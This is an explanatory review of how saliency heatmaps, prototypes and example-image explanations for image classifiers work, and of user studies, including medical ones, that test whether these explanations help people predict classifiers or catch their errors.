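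Suppose the label is Baird's Sparrow. For every number in every feature map, Grad-CAM computes how fast the score for Baird's Sparrow would change if that number rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each map to get one weight for the whole map, which is positive if a stronger response from that filter tends to raise the score and negative if it tends to lower it. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and replaces any negative total with zero:

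αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all positions (i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all feature maps k

Here y is the score for the label, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z is the number of positions in a map, αₖ is the weight of map k, and L is the heatmap.

The table shows an invented example with two feature maps and four positions. The filter for map 1 responds to streaks and to shadows that resemble them, and the filter for map 2 responds to rust-coloured feathers.

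| Position | Map 1 value | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 value | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Breast | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Wing | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weights are the average gradients, 0.5 for map 1 and −0.4 for map 2. The weighted sum at the breast is 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 × 0 = 2.0. At the head, it is 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.5, which becomes zero.

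The last step is to enlarge this small grid to the size of the photograph, smoothly fill in the values between grid points, and turn them into colours. If a photograph is 224 pixels wide, each column of a 14-column grid covers 16 pixels. The soft outline of a coloured patch therefore comes from the enlargement, not from anything the network detected. Software usually also rescales the values to give the highest one the strongest colour, so a bright red patch can appear even when the evidence for the label was weak.

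The user in this example would see a red patch on the bird's breast and almost nothing elsewhere. The rust-coloured cap was the strongest evidence against the label, but the head has the same value as the background in the heatmap. A standard heatmap omits evidence against the label, though Selvaraju and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of the gradients would produce a map of it.

### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

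Perturbation methods make heatmaps by altering the photograph and running the classifier again. The simplest, occlusion, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score falls. LIME divides the photograph into segments, hides different combinations of them, and estimates how much each segment contributed. These methods don't need access to the network's internal numbers, but they need many runs for each photograph. Also, a bird with a grey square over its head looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall partly because the image is unfamiliar and not only because the head is hidden.

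Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion to check Grad-CAM on 2,510 photographs. The two methods' rankings of image regions had an average correlation of 0.254, higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 between occlusion and three older methods. That correlation is still low, so two heatmaps for the same label can highlight quite different parts of a photograph.

All of these methods produce one number for each position, so a heatmap cannot show whether the classifier responded to streaks or to a shadow there. A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and Grad-CAM adds them all together. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as showing "where" to look without showing "what" to look for.

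Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that a heatmap cannot mark influences such as contrast and lighting, because they affect the whole photograph. They also found that when a network fails to detect an object, the heatmap for that object is usually almost empty, which gives the viewer little idea of what was missing.

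### Predicting what the classifier will do

Researchers often test whether people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its output. The correct answer is the label the classifier will give, even if that label is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifications, scores these predictions separately from identifying the bird, because a person can recognise the species but not foresee that the model will misidentify it.

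Alqaraawi and colleagues showed 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs and asked whether a network would detect a cat in half of them and a horse in the other half. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false detections. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on these examples, but never on the photograph in question. Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without, which was only just a statistically significant difference. Showing the network's scores had no significant effect.

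Both groups did badly. The network detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four that did not contain one, so anyone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67.3% of cases when it was right in 42.9%.

Across both groups, people predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false detections and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of error. These figures seem to cover only the people who saw heatmaps, since they fit that group's overall score. If so, nearly all the benefit of the heatmaps came from photographs that the network got wrong. This reading is tentative, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not allow firm conclusions about each type of result.

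The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought mattered to the network. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were ones that a heatmap can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% among those who did not. The participants without heatmaps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Heatmaps may therefore draw attention away from properties that affect the network but have no single location.

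Colin and colleagues investigated when heatmaps help. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of about 240 in each of three scenarios. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's labels, and most groups also saw a heatmap with each image. Participants then predicted the network's labels for seven new images, shown without heatmaps because a heatmap can give away the label without teaching anything about how the network works.

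In one scenario, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by backgrounds such as snow or grass. In another, a network classified leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a network often confused kit foxes and red foxes. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds. SmoothGrad, the other method shown, averages gradients over several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

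| Scenario | No heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 53.7% | 55.6% |

SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM both helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad also helped significantly with the leaves, but Grad-CAM did not. None of the six heatmap methods that Colin and colleagues tested helped significantly with the foxes.

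They suggest this is because a heatmap helps only if people can see the relevant difference once they know where to look. Snow is obvious as soon as a heatmap highlights it. For the foxes, the heatmaps highlighted parts that look much the same in both species. Heatmaps also helped less when a computer measure of visual similarity rated the highlighted regions as more alike, which supports this explanation. Measures of the heatmaps' faithfulness did not predict which ones would be useful. But with only three scenarios, it is hard to separate the effect of similarity from the other differences between them.

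In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested people with machine learning experience on two tasks that developers might face. In the model selection task, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify each image correctly. One network was trained to detect buses and trains, while the other had learned from wrongly labelled images and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the counterfactual simulation task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

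Some participants saw Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad heatmaps. Others saw ideal synthetic heatmaps, which the researchers drew by simple rules so that most images with the same correct answer had the same highlighting pattern. If any heatmaps could help people on these tasks, these should have. The table compares people who saw no heatmaps with those who saw the ideal ones, either only on the 32 practice examples or on the test images as well.

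| Task | No heatmap | Ideal heatmap in practice only | Ideal heatmap in practice and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | 67.8% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Counterfactual simulation | 56.9% | 54.2% | 68.1% |

Neither these improvements nor those with the real heatmaps were statistically significant. Each average has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. But it gives little reason to expect a large benefit from ordinary heatmaps. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps throughout the model selection task scored 48.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the study's strict threshold for significance.

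Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the networks behaved. In the model selection task, 41.7% of those with ideal heatmaps mentioned that one network falsely detected cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps. In the blurring task, the heatmaps seemed to distract people from a simple pattern: if the network had detected no bus or train in the original image, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without heatmaps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with only 12.5% of those with real heatmaps and 33.3% of those with ideal ones.

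*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, April 2025) reports an experiment in which 166 graduates in information technology and related subjects estimated a classifier's accuracy. For each of 12 types of object, participants saw three images with heatmaps and guessed what percentage of images of that type the classifier labelled correctly. They then predicted which of six further images it would get right. Each person saw heatmaps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges.

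Grad-CAM gave the best results, but the differences were small. On average, participants' estimates of accuracy were off by 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. They made the wrong prediction for 37% of images with Grad-CAM and 40% with LIME. Kares and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so their results do not show whether any of the methods helped. Participants' ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. The standard mathematical measures of heatmap quality did not show Grad-CAM's advantage either, and most of them favoured Guided Backpropagation.

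### Which tasks heatmaps suit

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared heatmaps with no explanation. On at least one measure or in at least one condition, heatmaps improved performance in 55% of those 47 studies, worsened it in 30% and made no difference in 70%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many studies reported several results. They do not show how large the effects were, and only about half of all 68 studies reported statistical tests.

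Heatmaps were much more often useful when people had to work out what a classifier was doing than when they had to classify the images themselves. The most consistent benefits came from looking for biases, where a classifier relies on something it should ignore. In a 2016 example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%.

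Heatmaps are not fully reliable even for this purpose. Müller notes that developers may stop looking after finding one apparent problem. Müller also notes that in an experiment by the creators of TCAV, a concept-based method, people with heatmaps could not always tell whether a network had relied on the picture or its caption.

Heatmaps also helped people learn a classifier's strategy for difficult categories, as with the leaves, but didn't help them understand why it confused similar ones, as with the foxes. When people had to classify images themselves, Müller found no convincing evidence that heatmaps helped, whether the images were everyday objects, similar bird species or medical scans. In some studies, heatmaps made people more willing to accept wrong labels. However, when researchers used heatmaps as feedback while people learned to distinguish similar categories, the learners did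 better on a later test. Heatmaps might therefore be more useful to a birdwatcher studying sparrows than to one who only wants to know whether a label is right.

These results fit the way heatmaps work, because heatmaps help most when the difficulty is knowing where to look. Müller also found that heatmaps helped more in every study that combined them with information about what the classifier had found in the highlighted areas, such as concepts or similar images.

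### Sketches as an alternative

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) adds this missing information by drawing it. The system is built on a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts, such as a raised eyebrow, and then uses them to predict a label, such as "surprised". It uses Grad-CAM to locate each concept, extracts fine lines from the photograph and keeps those in the important areas. It then redraws these lines as a few curved strokes and adjusts them until the drawing resembles the photograph and fits the predicted label.

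The researchers showed 176 people images of faces for 33 to 167 milliseconds and asked which expression each image conveyed. The images included sketches, heatmaps, simple outlines and photographs. At 33 milliseconds, participants named the classifier's label more often from the sketches than from the photographs. The outlines had the same advantage over photographs, so it may come from line drawings in general. At longer durations, people recalled the facial movements behind the label better from the sketches than from the outlines or heatmaps.

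Heatmaps did worst, partly because participants saw them without the photograph underneath, which is not how people normally use them. Photographs that showed only the highlighted areas were easier to interpret. In interviews, ten people without medical training found heatmaps less helpful than line drawings when Zhang and colleagues laid both over photographs of skin lesions. One complained that the blurred colours hid the edge of the lesion, which matters because an irregular border can be a sign of melanoma.

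The face experiment measured how quickly a sketch conveys the classifier's label. It did not test whether people could detect the classifier's errors, which Zhang and colleagues name as a question for future work on overreliance. The sketches could mislead people when the classifier is wrong, because the system adjusts each drawing to resemble the predicted label. If the classifier misreads an angry face as happy, the sketch might make the face look happier than it is.

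### Why predicting a classifier is not the same as using it well

Someone using a bird app can already see its label, so she needs to judge whether the label is right, not predict it. Understanding the classifier can help if she learns when it makes mistakes. For example, a person who knows that a network associates snow with wolves can be suspicious when it labels a dog in the snow as a wolf. But the app's user might learn only that it tends to label small brown birds with shadows on their breasts as "Baird's Sparrow". She could then predict every label correctly and still accept the wrong ones, because she cannot tell which of the birds are Baird's Sparrows.

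The two tasks also require different amounts of attention. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared them using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either photographs of four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

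In one experiment, researchers told 183 people the true fat content and asked them to predict the AI's answer. Participants were right 64% of the time, whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. In another experiment, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations. When the AI was wrong, these participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. This difference did not appear in the prediction task. Most people preferred similar meals when predicting the AI's answers, but ingredient lists when making their own decisions.

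Neither explanation was a heatmap, so the size of the difference may not apply to heatmaps, but the likely reason for it does. A person has to study an explanation to predict what an AI will do, whereas someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found some support for this in a third study, in which 11 people talked through their reasoning while judging the meals. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them.

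## Whether heatmaps and example images help people catch errors

Since 2021, several research groups have tested whether heatmaps look different enough for people to notice when a label is wrong. They have also tested example images, which are photographs, or parts of photographs, from the classifier's training data that resemble the one being classified.

### Judging a prediction from its explanation alone

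HIVE was one of the first experiments to compare heatmaps with example images. In 2021 and 2022, Kim and colleagues at Princeton University ran 19 studies with 50 people each, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each study used one explanation method and one of two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the explanation for a single prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible labels side by side and tried to pick the correct label.

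Neither task normally showed the label names. Someone who sees the word "teapot" beside a picture of a teapot can answer without looking at the explanation, so hiding the names made people depend on the explanation. Hiding them also made the tasks less realistic, because the app's user knows that the label is "Baird's Sparrow" and can look the bird up.

Two of the four methods in HIVE, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. BagNet is a classifier that scores small regions of the photograph as evidence for each label, adds up the scores and returns the label with the highest total. Its heatmap for a label shows the score of each region.

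The other two methods use prototypes, which are small patches of training photographs that the model has learned to treat as typical of a class. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 bird species. It finds the region of the new photograph that most resembles each prototype, gives each match a similarity score, and returns the species with the highest weighted sum of scores. The user sees pairs of patches, such as the breast of the bird in the new photograph beside the breast of a Baird's Sparrow from the training data. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether one prototype is present in the photograph, and the result determines which prototype it checks next, until it reaches a species.

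ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the two prototype methods, give more information than most people can take in. A full ProtoPNet explanation has ten prototypes with their source photographs, heatmaps, scores and weights, and the bird version of ProtoTree has 511 decision points. Kim and colleagues therefore showed only the matched patches for ProtoPNet and shortened the path through ProtoTree.

The table gives the results of the agreement task. The last column gives d′, which measures how well people tell correct labels from wrong ones. Its values were calculated from the group averages in the previous two columns and are not from HIVE.

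| Explanation | Images | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | Everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

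People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. ProtoPNet users accepted about the same share of correct predictions but fewer wrong ones, so they were better at telling the two apart, though still poor at it. If a classifier were correct 80% of the time and people behaved like these two groups, 81% of the predictions they accepted would be correct with Grad-CAM and 85% with ProtoPNet, compared with 80% if they accepted every prediction.

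These calculations are rough. Participants differed widely, and averaging those who accept readily with those who seldom accept tends to make d′ look lower than it is for a typical person. Each group also had only 50 members, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, in which people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction. But HIVE had no condition without explanations. Because the label names were hidden, people in such a condition would have had nothing to judge, so the researchers compared the results with random guessing instead. People might accept about two-thirds of any AI system's predictions unless something looks badly wrong, so the experiment cannot show that the explanations caused the high acceptance. It does show that people found it hard to tell explanations of correct predictions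 from explanations of wrong ones.

The prototype methods also scored similarity differently from people. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked and compared the ratings with the models' scores. The correlation was 0.06 for ProtoTree, which is practically none, and there was no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. A user who checks whether two birds' breasts look alike may therefore not be checking the resemblance that the model measured.

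Participants still valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over the one they had just used. On average, participants wanted it to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) adapted HIVE's two tasks for newer classifiers in a pilot study. Each of the 33 participants saw bird photographs with four kinds of explanation: Grad-CAM, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and the paper's own method, IsoPartFormer. ProtoViT matches patches to prototypes, and PDiscoFormer shows how strongly each part of the bird supports the label. IsoPartFormer divides the bird into parts and processes each one separately, so the evidence it attributes to the head, for example, can come only from the head.

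In the pilot's agreement task, a participant's score was the average of the share of correct predictions they accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected, so guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 64.6% with Grad-CAM, 54.7% with ProtoViT, 53.4% with IsoPartFormer and 50.8% with PDiscoFormer. They rejected 57.1% of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 24.0% with PDiscoFormer.

On the same scale, Grad-CAM's result for birds in HIVE is 52.6%, so it went from one of the weakest methods in HIVE to the strongest in the pilot. The pilot used different photographs and had only 99 judgements for each method, which may account for the change. In computer tests, the importance IsoPartFormer gave to each part of a bird had a correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. In the pilot's small sample, this greater faithfulness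 did not visibly help people recognise wrong predictions.

### Choosing among four explanations

Heatmaps appear more useful in HIVE's distinction task, at least when the classifier is right. For birds the classifier labelled correctly, people picked the correct one of four Grad-CAM heatmaps 71.2% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The figures were 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. For birds it labelled wrongly, the figures fell to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet. HIVE does not report these figures for the prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

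The Grad-CAM result may have fallen so far because participants assumed that the heatmap that stood out belonged to the correct label. They also had to say which of the four labels the classifier had chosen. With Grad-CAM they were right 69.2% of the time when the classifier was correct and 53.6% when it was wrong, so the heatmap for the chosen label often stood out in both cases. If people took that label to be the correct one, they would do well when the classifier was right and fail when it was wrong, which is roughly what happened. The heatmaps seem to have helped them identify the classifier's choice, which the user of an app already knows.

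Participants who saw BagNet's heatmaps for its leading labels identified the label it had chosen only 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, even though BagNet always chooses the label whose heatmap contains the most evidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps look too much alike to the human eye. A heatmap for "Baird's Sparrow" may therefore look convincing partly because the user never sees the one for "Chipping Sparrow".

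The 2026 pilot showed the same pattern. When the classifier was right, participants picked the true species 57.1% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 54.0% with ProtoViT, 49.0% with Grad-CAM and 30.0% with PDiscoFormer. When it was wrong, all four figures were between 20% and 32%, close to the rate expected from guessing. Across all the photographs, participants were significantly more accurate with IsoPartFormer than with PDiscoFormer, but not significantly more accurate than with Grad-CAM or ProtoViT.

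### What an explanation adds to a label and a score

In ordinary use, people see a classifier's label and often a confidence score. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared people who also saw an explanation with a group that saw only the label and score. The study tested 320 laypeople, about half on everyday objects and animals from ImageNet and half on 120 dog breeds. Participants decided whether the classifier's label for each photograph was right. Beforehand, they all saw a one-sentence definition of the label and three typical photographs of it, so even those without an explanation had something to compare the picture with.

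One group saw no explanations, three saw heatmaps, and one saw example images. The first heatmap method was Grad-CAM. The second, Extremal Perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label the highest score. The third used separate software that highlights the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The example images, known as nearest neighbours, were the three training photographs with the predicted label that most resembled the user's picture, according to the classifier's internal measurements.

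| Shown with the label and score | Everyday objects: accuracy | Dog breeds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

None of the heatmaps made much difference for everyday objects. Grad-CAM was no better than the heatmap that contained no information about the classifier, which suggests that people learned little from it beyond where the main object was. The nearest neighbours did help. In one case, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, a kind of parrot. Grad-CAM highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label, but the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked.

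For dog breeds, nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps made people significantly less accurate. Few laypeople can tell a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog, so three neighbours of the wrong breed may look like a perfect match. The neighbours helped when people could see how they differed from the picture being classified. Similarly, the heatmaps in Colin and colleagues' experiment helped with huskies and wolves but not with foxes.

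The mix of images also affected these scores. In each set of 450 images, the classifier labeled only 150 correctly. It mislabeled another 150 ordinary photographs and 150 adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to fool it. A person who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs.

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurately people would judge labels on unaltered photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. They compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The rule was correct for 80.8% of the everyday objects. People with only the label and score reached 84.8%, and those with heatmaps did better, at up to 88.8%. For dogs, the rule reached 81.1%. The group with nearest neighbours got 82.9%, while people with only the label and score,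 or with any of the heatmaps, did worse than the rule.

Showing people nearest neighbours reduced their accuracy on dogs when most labels were wrong and increased it when most were right, probably because explanations made people generally more willing to accept labels. Nguyen and colleagues found this greater willingness with every explanation except the heatmap that ignored the classifier. On the adversarial dog images, where every label was wrong, people caught the most errors when they saw no explanation. But for everyday objects, nearest neighbours improved accuracy by about four percentage points on both natural and adversarial images. Greater willingness to accept labels could not have produced both gains, so here people seem to have become better at spotting errors.

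Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test on everyday objects with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. These groups are very small, but the result doesn't suggest that understanding how heatmaps work makes them more useful.

### Rejecting more labels or the right ones

A user who looks at nearest neighbours may not know which similarities mattered. In 2022, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* tested two new classifiers that show which parts of the images matched. They first find the 50 training photographs most similar to the picture as a whole. They then match the picture's five most relevant small patches with patches in each photograph, and rank the photographs again by how well these patches match. They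 choose the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these photographs, with boxes around the matched patches, so that she can compare corresponding parts, such as beaks.

About 60 people tested each kind of explanation on bird photographs. They saw the label, the score and six typical photographs of the predicted species, and decided whether the label was right. Half of the labels were wrong. The table compares an ordinary classifier without explanations, a classifier that shows whole photographs as nearest neighbours, and the two classifiers that match patches, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr. Some of the acceptance and rejection rates were calculated from other published figures. The last column shows how accurate each group would be if it behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 85% of the time, which is about how often these classifiers are right.

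| Explanation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy with 50% of labels right | Accuracy with 85% of labels right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87% |
| Matched patches (EMD-Corr) | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 80% |
| Matched patches (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81% |

Matched patches helped people reject more wrong labels than any other explanation in the experiment. In one example, both the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw whole photographs as neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw matched patches rejected it. The researchers suggest that nearest neighbours mislead people because they always look like the user's own picture, whether or not the label is right. The matched-patch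 explanations contained more varied pictures, and some of the boxes fell on uninformative background, which may have made people suspicious.

But people who saw matched patches also rejected more correct labels. Being more suspicious raises a user's score when half of the labels are wrong but lowers it when 85% are right, so the last column reverses the order, with nearest neighbours first and matched patches last. Somebody who accepted every label would score 85%, better than every group except the one with nearest neighbours. These figures are only an illustration, because people might become less suspicious if they met fewer errors. But they show that the experiment's own ranking depends on how many wrong labels the researchers included.

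The same rates give a d′ of about 1.05 without explanations, 1.04 and 1.17 with matched patches, and 1.35 with nearest neighbours. The last figure is uncertain because d′ is sensitive to small errors in the rates when people accept nearly all the correct labels. Each group also saw a different classifier's mistakes, on different photographs, and some mistakes are easier to spot than others. These results give little support to the idea that matched patches help people tell correct labels from wrong ones, and they do not establish that nearest neighbours do.

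One comparison kept the classifiers the same. Two further groups used EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr and saw the same kind of neighbours, but without the boxes. Their accuracy was 64.1% and 65.7%, each about four points lower than with the boxes, and both differences were statistically significant. Showing people which parts to compare therefore improved their decisions when there were equal numbers of correct and wrong labels.

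The boxes made no significant difference for everyday objects. People without explanations did best on these objects, getting 81.6% right, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for those who saw neighbours or matched patches. This seems to contradict Nguyen and colleagues, who found that nearest neighbours helped. Their comparison is more reliable because they used one classifier for all their groups.

The researchers also tested letting the classifier decide whenever its confidence was high and having people check only the remaining labels. For everyday objects, this was on average 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone. For birds, the average gain was only 0.02 points. CHM-Corr did best, with a gain of 0.8 points, while the classifier with nearest neighbours lost 0.7.

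### When people have already answered

All the experiments so far asked people to judge a prediction without first giving their own answer. In 2024, Casolin and colleagues used a sequential design instead. Their 274 participants first identified the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. They then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds (58%), making it about as accurate as the participants. This made the test fair, because people could not improve much by following the AI every time.

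One group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw a heatmap made with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the score. The third saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, without their labels, and the fourth saw the same neighbours with heatmaps drawn over them. The table includes RAIR, which measures how often people accepted good corrections, and RSR, which measures how often they kept correct answers despite wrong advice.

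| Explanation | First answers correct | Final answers correct | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Neighbours with heatmaps | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The example images made people more willing to switch, whether or not the AI was right. People who saw examples accepted significantly more good corrections than those who saw only a heatmap, and gave up significantly more correct answers than those who saw no explanation. Final accuracy was about the same in all four groups, though slightly higher in the group without explanations. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a d′ of about 1.0 for the group without explanations and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the others. These values are imprecise because each person saw only five wrong suggestions,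 but they give no evidence that explanations helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

Adding heatmaps to the examples did not help either, although the combination could have shown people both a similar bird and the features that made it similar, as the boxes around matched patches do. Casolin and colleagues suspect that the combination overloaded people because it repeated the same information in another form.

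In a second part of the experiment, participants saw only an explanation and had to guess which species the AI had suggested. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had suggested, people with examples guessed correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people with heatmaps. For somebody deciding which species to record, two clear pictures of Baird's Sparrow may make that answer more believable even when it is wrong.

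### Heatmaps and annotations for doctors

Doctors know much more about X-rays than most participants in these experiments knew about birds, so they might make better use of the same explanations. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this with 222 physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Some were radiologists, and the others worked in internal or emergency medicine and had less training in reading X-rays. Each physician reviewed eight cases, six of which the researchers could analyse. Each case had a short patient description, a chest X-ray and a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays had annotations marking where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers told participants that the advice came either from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist.

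The annotations improved the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7%, which was statistically significant and raised it to the same level as the radiologists'. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could have been due to chance, and seemed to benefit mainly on the one case most physicians found difficult. The annotations had little effect on either group's confidence, although the radiologists were more confident when they believed the advice came from an AI.

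All the advice in this experiment was correct, so anyone who followed it more often would have become more accurate. Gaube and colleagues therefore show that an annotation can help less specialised doctors recognise a finding that is there. Testing whether it would also make them more likely to see a finding that isn't there requires wrong advice, which Kayser and colleagues included when they tested heatmaps on clinicians.

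Most medical research on explanations does not test whether they lead clinicians to accept the AI's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and related methods appeared in 37 of them. The studies were mostly small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's errors. Explanations helped in two of these, made matters worse in two, had mixed results in one and had no effect in one.

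The review's figures for diagnostic decisions look much better, with 23 of 34 studies reporting a positive effect. But some of these studies compared clinicians who had an AI with explanations to clinicians who had no AI. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The prediction accounts for 5.2 points of the improvement and the heatmap for at most 0.8, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons were wrong in 31% of the changes they made because of the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues list this study among the positive results, but also note that the heatmaps added nothing measurable.

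Other relatively careful studies in the review gave no stronger evidence that heatmaps help. Twenty-eight clinicians assessing breast images made less accurate diagnoses when the system added maps of the tumour's location to its prediction. In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not change their diagnoses. A study at three medical centres did report better diagnoses after clinicians began using a system with explanations, so the results may depend on speciality and setting.

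The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues mention involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with added numerical information reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left this experiment out of their main analysis because its researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. The result therefore cannot be due to the technical flaws of a particular heatmap method. In another study outside the main analysis, eye-tracking showed that physicians looked at explanations no more closely when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

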